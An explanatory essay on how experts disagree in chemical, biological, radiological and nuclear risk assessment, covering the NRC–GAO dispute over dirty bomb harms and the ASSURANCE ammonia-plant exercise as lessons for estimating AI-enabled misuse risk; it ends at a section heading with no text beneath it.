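# How experts disagree about the worst chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and what this teaches about assessing AI-enabled misuse

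## What a risk assessment contains and where experts can disagree

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. Governments and companies use it to decide where to put a chemical store, whether to license a reactor, which pathogens a laboratory may handle and how much to spend on guarding against terrorism. Officials group the gravest hazards as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Specialists have studied all four for decades but still disagree about which outcomes are worst, how likely they are and which deserve attention first. These disagreements are easier to follow once one knows the parts of an assessment, because experts can report the same final number while disagreeing about every estimate behind it, and a single assumption can put their numbers a factor of ten apart.

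### Three questions

The usual definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, a specific sequence of events that leads from an initial fault or decision to harm. The analyst then gives each scenario a likelihood and a consequence, which may be measured in deaths, cases of illness, money or the area of land that people can no longer use. The risk is the full list of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences.

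On this definition, a risk is different from a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, however unlikely. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one. Safeguards account for the difference. They think safeguards can make a risk as small as people are willing to pay for, but never zero.

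People who have to decide something usually want one number instead of a list. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the common recipe: multiply the probability of an unwanted event, normally per year, by its consequences. With several scenarios the products add up:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario in a given year and x is the harm it would do. If x is measured in deaths, the result is in deaths per year.

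Kaplan and Garrick called this way of defining risk misleading. For example, an accident that kills ten people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths per year. So does an accident that kills 10,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance, yet hardly anyone would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows, for every level of harm, how likely it is that the harm will be at least that great. The curve keeps rare disasters visible, but it makes comparison harder because the curves for two designs can cross, and then neither design is riskier at every level of harm. People still use expected harm because budgeting requires a common unit, but it is an average, and the worst CBRN scenarios are far from the average.

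### A tank with two safeguards

Catastrophes are usually too rare to count, so assessors estimate their probability from smaller events that happen more often. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into component events, gives each a probability and combines them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

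Risk assessments rely mainly on two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward, splitting at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome and works backward to what would have to be true for it to happen, which the NRC's *Fault tree handbook* classes as a deductive method. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

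A hypothetical storage tank shows how fault trees and event trees fit together. Once every ten years, on average, a pump keeps running when it should have stopped. An alarm should then alert an operator, and if nobody acts, an automatic valve should close. The alarm's fault tree has an OR gate because the alarm fails if its level sensor misreads (1 time in 1,000) or if nobody responds (9 in 1,000), so it fails about 1 time in 100. The valve also fails about 1 time in 100, either because its own sensor misreads (1 in 1,000) or because it sticks (9 in 1,000). The event tree combines these two probabilities with the pump's failure rate. If the safeguards fail independently, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times per year on average, or once in 100,000 years.

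Now suppose that the alarm and the valve share a sensor. Each safeguard, tested alone, still fails 1 time in 100, but a sensor misreading now disables both. The chance that both fail is the chance of a misreading (0.001) plus the chance that the operator misses the alarm and the valve sticks (0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008).

| What happens after the pump overruns | Frequency per year, separate sensors | Frequency per year, one shared sensor |
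|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the pump | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| The alarm fails but the valve closes | 0.00099 | 0.00089 |
| Both fail and the tank overflows | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

The overflow now happens about once in 9,000 years. This is eleven times as often, slightly more than an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed the increase. If the two safeguards always failed together, the overflow would happen once in 1,000 years. The estimate can therefore change by a factor of 100 even if every individual failure rate stays the same.

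Real assessments have many more parts, and the number of possible links grows faster than the number of parts. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might depend on each other, and a model with ten has forty-five. They report that most current models of AI risk assume the inputs are independent, which they think is rarely justified.

### Accidents and attacks

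Serious accidents are rare because they depend on unlucky coincidences, such as a sensor failing just when that would do the most damage. The need for such coincidences gives much less protection against an attacker, who picks the moment, the target and the weakest safeguard.

Attackers also learn. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages to steal passwords or gain other access. An attacker learns from a hundred failed attempts something that helps with the next one, so a simple statistical model that treats every attempt as independent, with the same odds, will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in. Attacks have no equivalent of the pump's maintenance record, because their frequency depends on how many people want to commit them and whether those people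 expect to succeed, and both can change within months.

For these reasons, assessors usually treat accidents and deliberate attacks separately. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts malicious use and malfunctions in separate categories. The separation matters most for estimating likelihood. Much of the work on consequences applies to both, because the wind carries a toxic gas the same way whether a valve stuck or somebody opened it.

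### Kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains however much anybody learns. Someone who knows exactly how often a bent coin lands heads still cannot be sure how the next toss will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who does not know how often the coin lands heads could remove nearly all of that uncertainty by tossing it ten thousand times. For the tank, the year in which the pump next overruns is an aleatory uncertainty, while whether it overruns once in ten years or once in five is an epistemic one.

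Epistemic uncertainty has three common sources, which Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, set out for US nuclear regulation:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs. Failures of good equipment are rare, so the data are thin, and it is not always clear from a maintenance record whether a logged fault would really have stopped the component from doing its job.
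- Model uncertainty arises where several ways of representing something are defensible and none is clearly right. Analysts may not know, for instance, whether a system needs one working pump or two in a particular emergency.
- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis. Others are scenarios that nobody has recognised.

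Analysts have better methods for handling uncertainty about inputs than uncertainty about models. Drouin and colleagues consider the treatment of inputs fairly mature. Analysts put a probability distribution on each input and carry it through the calculation. When they are unsure which model is right, they typically just choose one. An error band around a published estimate may therefore cover little besides uncertainty in the inputs.

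Missing scenarios are the hardest case. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding a line called "other" to the list, with a probability like any other line. This is sensible, and there is always some evidence for estimating that probability, since nothing of the kind has happened yet, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. A thousand years of combined experience with similar tanks, without a surprise, is still compatible (at the conventional 95% level) with a surprise every 330 years or so, which is about 300 times the frequency calculated for the tank with separate sensors. The "other" line could therefore be much larger than all the risk the analyst calculated. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness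 in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that such assessments systematically underestimate risk because the known causes of an accident can be a small fraction of all its causes, especially in new systems.

Kaplan and Garrick also believed that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but it does not describe working analysts very well. When seven expert teams studied one ammonia store, their estimates differed widely. To account for part of the spread, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, added a category called "operational" uncertainty. It covers analysts' choices about which database to trust, which physical model to run and where to draw the boundary of the study, as well as what their training inclines them to look for. Different people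 running the same computer program have got significantly different results. Lauridsen and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was narrower than the spread between the teams, which suggests that an expert's own error bar can be a poor guide to what another expert will estimate.

### Five things to disagree about

Disagreements about risk can enter at five points, roughly in the order in which an assessor does the work.

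1. Which harms count. An assessor who counts only deaths will give a score of zero to an event that kills nobody and empties a city district for years. Kaplan and Garrick allow several kinds of damage to appear side by side, but their definition supplies no exchange rate between a death and a lost home.
2. Which scenarios exist. An analyst who never thinks to ask about a shared sensor will leave the shared failure off the list, and no later arithmetic can put it back.
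3. How likely each scenario is. Here the quarrel may be over data, over independence, or over the intentions of people whom nobody has interviewed.
4. How much harm each would do. The size of a release is only the start. The death toll also depends on the weather, on who is nearby and on how the body responds to a given dose, and for some hazards that last relationship is itself in dispute.
5. Which risk deserves attention first. Experts can agree on every number and still differ here. One may rank by expected harm and another by the worst case, which Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define as the scenario with the highest consequence that is physically possible. Cost matters too. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits, so that a small risk is unacceptable if a little money would remove it.

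These disagreements do not always show in the result. If one expert thinks an accident is ten times as likely as a colleague does, but would kill a tenth as many people, the two will report the same expected harm and want quite different things done about it.

### AI-enabled misuse and uplift

AI-enabled misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example by someone who seeks its help with a chemical or biological weapon. Uplift is how much the AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other available resources. Researchers measure it by giving one group an AI system and another group only the internet, often, as Bengio and colleagues explain, on harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. If 10 in 100 novices finish such a task with the internet and 15 in 100 with the AI system, the uplift is five percentage points, a 50% increase in successes.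 Jackson and colleagues insist that an AI system's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, and they complain that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in AI companies' safety policies, has no agreed numerical definition. Assessors draw on the four older fields partly for their methods, since analysts there have spent decades estimating the risk of disasters that have rarely or never happened. These methods fit AI imperfectly, because they assume that analysts can specify in advance how a system will fail, and with a general-purpose AI system they often cannot. Assessors also need the older fields' risk estimates, because uplift increases a risk that already exists. If AI doubles the yearly chance of a successful attack, a chance of one in a million becomes two in a million, and a chance of one in a thousand becomes two in a thousand. Two assessors who agree about the AI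 system can therefore differ a thousandfold about the risk it adds, entirely because of an older disagreement about chemistry, biology or nuclear materials.

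## Deciding which harms count: the dispute over dirty bombs

An assessor has to choose which harms to count before estimating anything, and for some risks that choice largely determines the result. Two US government bodies disagree about dirty bombs largely because they count different harms. Both expect radiation from a dirty bomb to kill few people or none. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian radioactive material, bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wants the rules to also account for economic damage and deaths during evacuation.

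### Why radiation would probably kill few people

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, which hospitals and industry keep for uses such as treating cancer and checking metal welds. It is not a nuclear weapon, and its blast is no larger than that of the explosives alone. Radiation kills quickly only when someone absorbs a large dose in a short time. Scattering makes such a dose less likely because the material is spread thinly over an area that people can leave.

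Most of the dispute concerns fairly small radioactive sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its *Frequently asked questions about NRC's response to the 2019 GAO audit* that someone would have to keep such a source, unshielded, in a pocket for days or weeks before it did permanent damage. If a bomb scattered the source, the NRC expects that the explosion, not the radiation, would cause the injuries. Low doses may cause cancers years later, though specialists dispute how many.

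A dirty bomb would leave radioactive material on streets and buildings. People might flee, some might be unable to return home for a long time, and someone would have to pay for the cleanup. NRC does not dispute this, and its 2014 guidance, quoted in GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), called dirty bombs "weapons of mass disruption".

### Two ways of counting

NRC counts deaths from acute radiation exposure within a few months, and injuries that appear once a dose passes a threshold, such as skin damage or sterility. When its staff proposed counting prompt deaths in 2004, they noted that land contamination might be worth counting too. The commissioners who head the agency approved the proposal in January 2005 and told the staff not to develop criteria for contamination or economic loss on their own. NRC reconsidered its criteria after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear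 plant in Japan and kept them. GAO could not establish why the commissioners had ruled out these wider harms.

In July 2018 GAO and the National Academies of Sciences held a two-day meeting of 18 experts from regulators, universities, national laboratories, industry and elsewhere. They included John Garrick, who co-wrote the three-question definition of risk. According to GAO, the experts generally agreed that economic and social damage and evacuation deaths were relevant measures of a dirty bomb's harm. They saw limited value in measuring prompt radiation deaths, because a dirty bomb was unlikely to cause any.

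GAO also relied on two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, which modelled a dirty bomb in New York City. The 2017 study assumed a "category 1" quantity of radioactive material, and the 2018 study a "category 3" quantity. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's system, category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can permanently injure a person who handles it or stays close to it, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times.

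| Sandia's estimates | Category 1 device | Category 3 device |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the US economy | about $30 billion | about $24 billion |
| People evacuated | about 195,000 | about 102,000 |
| People relocated | about 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| Deaths from the evacuation | about 1,500 | about 800 |
| Prompt deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |

The smaller device contains less than a hundredth as much material as the larger one, but its economic cost is only a fifth lower and it causes only about half as many evacuation deaths. Neither device causes prompt radiation deaths, so by that measure both look no worse than an ordinary bomb.

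One of the experts pointed out that NRC's criteria would hardly justify special protection for category 1 and 2 material either, yet NRC protects both. A dirty bomb made with such material would probably cause no prompt radiation deaths. NRC can partly answer this objection, because it also considers attacks that expose people to radiation without an explosion. A category 2 source can kill or permanently injure someone who stays in contact with it for hours or days.

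### NRC's objections

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit*, the staff say that GAO relied on "faulty assumptions". Some of their objections are good.

In a letter, NRC accused GAO of drawing "overarching conclusions" from the remarks of one or two panel members at the expert meeting (quoted in De Luce, 2019, *Nuclear regulators do not recognize full danger of dirty bomb, says watchdog*). Outsiders cannot easily check this because GAO did not report how many experts agreed with each statement. It generally wrote "experts generally agreed" when several people had made a point, the evidence seemed sound and nobody had contradicted it with specific evidence, so the phrase could hide the disagreement of an expert who stayed silent. GAO does acknowledge that the regulators at the meeting saw things differently from the others. One participant argued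 that thefts of category 3 sources were too few to justify the cost of more protection. The panel was also not fully independent of the Sandia work, since one panel member, Vanessa Vargas, had co-written the 2017 study.

The objection to the estimates of evacuation deaths is stronger. Sandia used Fukushima as its baseline, and both of its estimates imply about one death for every 130 people evacuated. But at Fukushima an earthquake and tsunami had just wrecked infrastructure and stretched the emergency services, which a dirty bomb would not do. NRC adds that official advice in a radiological emergency is to go indoors and stay there, and that GAO's figure assumes nobody will follow it.

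If the true death rate were a tenth of Sandia's, the estimates would fall to about 150 and 80 deaths, still more than radiation would cause. They would fall much further if nearly everyone stayed indoors. But federal guidelines recommend evacuation where the expected radiation dose is high enough, and one of GAO's experts thought many people outside the official zone would leave without being told to. This part of the dispute is about how frightened people would behave, and no city has yet had to respond to a dirty bomb.

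The economic figures could be too high or too low. Sandia gave no range for either estimate, and it had less time for the 2018 study, so it relied partly on scaling down the earlier results. One expert thought the costs too low, because New York is unusually well prepared and local authorities tend to demand a more thorough cleanup than federal standards require. The NRC thinks contamination from a category 3 device would probably cover a small area, and that the city would reopen soon after the criminal investigation. So the two sides disagree about how much damage there would be and whether that kind of damage should count.

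NRC also objected that GAO had considered only the consequences of an attack and ignored its likelihood. GAO replied that NRC itself accepts that a credible threat exists, and that earlier audits had found gaps in security. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't include a probability, and Sandia did not estimate one. GAO's evidence supports the claim that a dirty bomb could do great damage, but it provides much less information about the size of the risk.

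### What two accidents cost

In May 2019 a contractor accidentally broke open a sealed caesium source at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. About 1.25 curies (a unit of radioactivity) escaped, a category 4 quantity, which is unlikely to injure anyone permanently. The contamination spread through the building via the ventilation and a lift shaft. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the building stayed closed until April 2021, more than 80 research programmes were disrupted and the total cost was $156 million. All the harm it describes is financial loss or disruption, so NRC's criteria would count it as zero.

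Harborview is good evidence that a small release can be very expensive. It is weaker evidence for Sandia's totals, which are more than 150 times as large and depend on what happens when contamination covers part of a city instead of one building and a neighbouring roof.

The accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 was far worse. Two people found an abandoned medical machine, took out about 1,400 curies of caesium without knowing what it was, and passed it on to several families. Some people rubbed it on their skin or ate with contaminated hands. Four people died and 20 went to hospital. The authorities monitored 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them. The caesium also contaminated 85 houses. The cleanup included demolishing homes and left 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

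Goiânia shows that radioactive material outside proper control can kill directly, so the harm NRC counts is real. But the people with the worst contamination had handled the caesium themselves, which is different from standing in a street after an explosion. GAO presents the accident as an example of what a dirty bomb could do, but it better illustrates how far disruption can spread beyond the people who are contaminated.

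### Which material gets protection

NRC's definition of harm determines what its rules protect. Since 2013 its enhanced security rules have covered only category 1 and 2 material. About 80,000 quantities of this material are in use in the United States. Companies and hospitals that hold it must run background checks on staff with unescorted access, monitor storage areas continuously and coordinate with local police. They must lock up category 3 material when it is in storage and keep it under surveillance when it is not, but most of the additional requirements do not apply. GAO wants stronger protection for some category 3 material, arguing that it could do nearly as much economic damage as category 1 and 2 material.

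Other parts of the government already act on the wider definition. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, pays for voluntary security upgrades, removes unwanted sources and helps hospitals switch to equipment that needs no radioactive material. The Department of Homeland Security helps cities buy radiation detectors and train police to use them. Both departments count economic and social damage, so their programmes also cover category 3 material. One part of the government therefore spends money on securing material that another part has decided does not need the extra protection.

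In 2017 NRC's staff considered adding category 3 sources and licences to the national tracking systems and concluded that the risk did not justify the cost. GAO puts that cost at about $27 million over ten years and objects that the staff had not quantified the benefits. If a successful attack would cost $24 billion, tracking pays for itself once it lowers the chance of an attack during those ten years by about 1 in 900, even without counting deaths from the evacuation. If only prompt radiation deaths count, preventing a dirty bomb of this kind has no benefit to weigh against the cost. Likelihood also matters, because if the chance of such an attack over the decade is already below 1 in 900, even a system certain to prevent it would cost more than it saved.

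By GAO's count in 2024, NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations on radioactive material that GAO had made since 2012. The other agencies had carried out nearly all of theirs. After GAO's investigators used a false identity to buy category 3 material in 2022, NRC staff drafted a rule requiring stricter checks on buyers, but the proposal lapsed in March 2024 when the commissioners split 2–2.

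GAO has made little progress since. A bill introduced in February 2025 would direct NRC to consider economic and social consequences, but GAO found in February 2026 that it had not advanced beyond committee. In April 2025 NRC still disagreed with the recommendation to widen its criteria. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to NRC's chairman, reports that the agency had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. It also reports that NRC had implemented every recommendation GAO made to it five years earlier, so NRC does not simply ignore GAO.

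In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed loosening the rules even for category 1 and 2 material. Its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would, among other changes, end the background investigations that staff must repeat every ten years and require coordination with local police every three years instead of every year. NRC argues that no repeat investigation since 2013 has led an employer to withdraw anyone's access. That is fair evidence that the investigations catch few people, but it cannot show how many they deter.

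### Choices for the assessor

Anyone who assesses such a risk has to decide whether to count deaths, economic losses or both. Combining them into a single total requires putting a price on a death. At a hypothetical $10 million per death, Sandia's larger device does $45 billion of harm and the smaller one $32 billion. Listing the two separately avoids setting a price, but whoever sets the budget still has to weigh one against the other. A company that defines catastrophic AI misuse by a number of deaths or dollars faces the same choice.

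Indirect harm is harder to assess than direct harm because it is unclear where to stop counting. Cleanup costs clearly belong to a dirty bomb, but it is less clear whether a lost tourist season or a scientist's interrupted career does. One of GAO's experts, a regulator, warned that such effects are difficult to quantify and that any model behind a regulation has to be reproducible. These difficulties justify setting and stating a boundary, but not leaving indirect harm out entirely. Leaving it out amounts to estimating it at zero, which would have been wrong by $156 million at Harborview.

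Deaths caused by the response are the hardest to count. They belong in the total because nobody would have evacuated without the attack, but they also depend on what officials advise and whether people follow it. Persuading people to stay indoors might therefore save more lives than adding security where radioactive material is stored. Combining these deaths with the radiation deaths hides that option. It is better to list them separately and state how many people the estimate assumes will leave, since on Sandia's figures changing that assumption can cut the larger device's estimated toll from 1,500 deaths to almost none.

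## Listing accidents and estimating their frequency: chemical plants

Once assessors know which harms to count, they have to list the accidents that could cause them and estimate how often each would happen. In two European exercises, separate teams of experts did this for the same chemical plant. The teams in the second exercise largely agreed on which accidents mattered, but not on their frequency. Their estimates of how often one pipe would rupture differed by a factor of 20,000. This was partly because they assumed different pipe lengths and hours of use, and partly because the team with the highest estimate attributed most of the risk to outside damage, such as a collision.

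### Two exercises

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the first exercise, which ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports "very large differences" between the teams' results. The organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, so they designed the second exercise, also called ASSURANCE, to compare the teams' work at every stage.

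ASSURANCE ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Its seven teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and a British regulator. The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory compared the teams' results.

The plant stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. Ammonia is a toxic gas at ordinary temperatures, so the plant kept it liquid, either cooled to −33 °C in a 15,000-tonne tank or pressurised in ten tanks of up to 100 tonnes each. The ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. The plant was real, but its owners wanted it to stay anonymous, so the coordinators changed its surroundings and weather. They also assumed that more people lived nearby than really did.

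All the teams read the same documents, spent two days at the site and then sent in questions. Every team received the answers, and the group agreed on common assumptions for questions that remained open. Each team listed the hazards using its own method, and the group then chose eleven accidents for every team to assess.

### Which accidents could happen

Some teams worked forward from individual faults, one used a kind of fault tree, and others used checklists drawn from past accidents. *ASSURANCE ASSessment of the Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Hourtolou, 2002) reports that the group had no difficulty agreeing on the eleven accidents despite these different methods. Hourtolou worked for INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, which supplied one of the teams.

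This agreement is encouraging, but ammonia stores are a familiar kind of plant with a history of accidents to learn from. The teams also agreed less when choosing which accidents to analyse in depth. All seven picked a rupture of the main pipe out of the refrigerated tank, but only four picked a rupture of a tank on board a ship, which was later estimated to cause harm at the greatest distances of all.

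The teams also used the same words for very different frequencies. As Hourtolou points out, one team called an accident "probable" if it would happen between once in 100,000 years and once in ten million years, a range that another team called very improbable. Most teams changed their definitions from project to project. This did little harm in the exercise, because the teams went on to use numbers, but an official who read only the words could easily have been misled.

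### Five estimates for one pipe

Six teams estimated frequencies, and five gave one for a 10-inch pipe between the refrigerated tank and the ship terminal. Their first estimates ranged from 0.02 to 400 ruptures per million years (2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year). The coordinators then told all the teams to assume 10 metres of pipe, in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the range narrowed to 0.8–4.6. The table, compiled from Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, gives both sets of estimates in ruptures per million years.

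| Team | Length of pipe first assumed | Time in use first assumed | First estimate | Estimate with common inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 m | one day per century | 0.039 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10 m | 8,000 hours a year | 400 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 100 m | 20 hours a year | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 800 m | all year | 70 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 900 m | all year | 170 | 1.8 |

To estimate how often a pipe will rupture, the analyst multiplies the rupture rate for one metre by the pipe's length and by the fraction of the year in which it is in use. Team 4 assumed 0.1 ruptures per million years for each metre, which gives 10 per million years for 100 metres. The pipe was in use for only 20 of the 8,760 hours in a year, which reduces the estimate to about 0.02. Team 7 assumed 0.2 per metre, which gives 180 for 900 metres in constant use, close to its published figure of 170.

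So team 7 assumed twice the rupture rate, nine times the length and 438 times the hours. Only the rupture rate requires expertise in how pipes fail, and it contributed least to the gap. Somebody at the plant could have settled the other two. Once the coordinators set those two values, the estimates of teams 1, 4, 5 and 7, which had differed by a factor of 8,500, differed by at most a factor of 2.3.

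Team 3's estimate fell from 400 to 4.6, even though the team had assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours from the start. Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain the fall, but they note that damage from outside dominated the team's first estimate, so the team presumably revised that judgment. If it had kept its first estimate, the five teams would still have differed by a factor of 500 after the coordinators fixed the length and hours.

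The teams chose such different lengths partly because the accident was poorly specified. The eleven accidents came from the list of a team that did not calculate frequencies, so it only needed to know where the pipe broke and how much ammonia would escape. Calculating a frequency also requires the length of pipe that could break, which the description did not include.

The later estimates agree because every team used the same pipe length and hours of use, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. If the pipe is in use for only 20 hours a year, as team 4 first assumed, the later estimates are all about 400 times too high.

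### Gaps that remained

Common inputs did not help equally with every accident. The ranges below are again in events per million years.

| Accident | First estimates | Highest ÷ lowest | With common inputs | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.02–400 | 20,000 | 0.8–4.6 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 0.034–230 | 6,800 | 0.34–15 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 0.01–1 | 100 | 0.01–0.5 | 50 |
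| Ship's unloading arm ruptures or disconnects | 4.1–5,800 | 1,400 | 13–8,000 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm ruptures or disconnects | 0.15–3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15–2,100 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 0.0015–0.23 | 150 | 0.0015–4.7 | 3,100 |

The truck's unloading arm is the jointed pipe that connects a truck to the plant. Once every team assumed ten deliveries a year, five of the six estimates fell within a factor of 40 of each other, but Team 3's remained far higher. Team 3 had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still connected, a flange (a joint between pipes) is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team had to guess the frequencies of the other three, and those guesses accounted for most of its total.

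Lauridsen and colleagues call team 3's estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It amounts to one accident in about 4,800 deliveries, compared with one in 67 million for the lowest estimate. But a truck driving off while still connected is a plausible cause, and a lack of data doesn't justify leaving it out. The other teams may have partly covered it, since a published rupture rate can include many causes. Discarding team 3's estimate would make the experts seem to agree more, but it wouldn't show that the other five teams were right. Records of trucks driving off while connected at similar sites would be more useful.

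The result for the truck's tank is stranger, because common inputs widened the range of estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining differences were mostly one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their table, estimates for the truck's tank also differ by a factor of 3,100, which they do not discuss. That difference comes entirely from team 5, whose estimate rose from 0.0074 to 4.7 ruptures per million years.

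Team 5's published figure of 4.7 ruptures per million years may be a mistake. The team had started from a rate of 6.5 for a tank in constant use. For a truck on site ten hours a year, that gives 0.0074, which matches the team's first estimate. The common inputs put the time on site at 15 hours, which should have given about 0.011. The published figure is much closer to the rate for a truck always on site, so the team may have failed to adjust properly for the time on site. Hourtolou gives the same 4.7 without explaining it. With 0.011 instead, the teams' estimates would differ by a factor of 80.

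Teams 1 and 2 took their rupture rates for the refrigerated tank from the same source, but team 1's rate was 50 times team 2's, apparently because they understood the tank's design differently. Team 1 described a tank with a protective outer shell, while team 2 described a "full containment" tank, whose outer wall is meant to hold all the contents if the inner wall fails.

A team's error range would not necessarily reflect any of these differences. In the earlier exercise on the reliability of engineering systems, each team's range was narrower than the spread between teams, and the pipe in ASSURANCE suggests how this can happen. A team can put an error range on the rupture rate per metre, but that range does not allow for the possibility that the team has counted the wrong 900 metres.

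### Agreement about the order

The teams that calculated frequencies agreed much better about which accidents were more likely. In the first round, four of the six ranked the accident at the ship's unloading arm most likely. With common inputs, all six did, although their estimates of its frequency still differed by a factor of 600. All except team 4 ranked a rupture of the truck's tank least likely in the first round. Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement on this, but team 4 ranked the 10-inch pipe lower. With common inputs, four of the six ranked the truck's tank last.

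A ranking like this helps a plant manager decide which equipment to inspect first. Checking whether the plant meets a fixed safety limit requires frequency estimates that are roughly correct, not just in the right order.

Team 6, from INERIS, used a deterministic method, which assigned no frequencies. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident to happen, and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. Its ranking was almost the reverse of the other teams'. It placed a rupture of the truck's tank, which the other teams considered very unlikely, among the most likely accidents, and an accident involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely.

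The method went wrong because it counted safeguards regardless of how reliable they were. It counted a strong steel tank that ruptures once in many millions of years as one safeguard, but four safeguards that each fail half the time as four. Even if those four are independent, they will all fail together in 1 case out of 16.

Hourtolou describes INERIS's ranking method as experimental and says that by 2002 it no longer necessarily reflected the institute's practice. Hourtolou also cautions that frequencies take a long time to estimate and that the data are weakest for the rare and severe accidents that matter most. Those criticisms are fair, but counting safeguards has the same problem, because it relies on an unstated judgment about how reliable each safeguard is.

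### How far the gas would spread

The teams also estimated how far away the ammonia would still be dangerous. One measure was the distance at which its concentration in the air would fall to 6,200 parts per million (ppm), enough to kill about 1% of people who breathed it for half an hour.

The teams disagreed most about a ruptured ship's tank. With a wind of 5 metres per second, their estimated distances ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres. When cold liquid ammonia spills onto water, some of it dissolves and some evaporates, and only the part that evaporates can drift towards people. The teams' estimates of that part ranged from 8% to 60% of the spill. This 7.5-fold difference explains only part of the 17-fold difference in distances. Lauridsen and colleagues considered the science on this question unsettled, unlike the science on most of the others.

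Ammonia gas is lighter than air at the same temperature, but a cold cloud containing droplets of liquid ammonia can be heavier than air and stay near the ground. In a case study of a break in the main pipe from the refrigerated tank, two teams assumed that about 4% of the liquid would stay in the air as droplets, so they modelled a cloud heavier than air. Three others modelled a cloud about as dense as air. Team 2 modelled a cloud lighter than air and got much shorter distances than the other teams.

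Hourtolou describes several attempts to isolate such choices by fixing everything that came before them. When the group fixed the rate at which refrigerated ammonia leaked, the teams' estimates of its evaporation rate still ranged from 54 to 264 kilograms per second. When the group fixed the size and initial dilution of a cloud from a burst pressurised tank, estimates of the distance at which it would thin to 500 ppm ranged from 1,500 metres to more than 10 kilometres. INERIS also put the same inputs into two versions of one computer program and got noticeably different distances.

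The teams had to make some choices when they used one model's output as another's input. When a long pipeline breaks, ammonia rushes out at first, but the flow quickly drops. The teams' programs for calculating how the gas spreads accepted only a constant flow, so most teams entered an average over several minutes, while team 6 entered the initial peak. The teams broadly agreed about the physics of the leak but got different distances because team 6 chose to be more cautious.

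The differences in frequency and distance affected the final results. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the estimated number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without team 3. Officials using such results to decide where people may build could therefore have reached very different decisions. Another combined result varied less. Five teams estimated how far from the plant a permanent resident's risk of being killed would fall to one in a million per year, and their answers differed only by a factor of two.

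### Three meanings of "catastrophic rupture"

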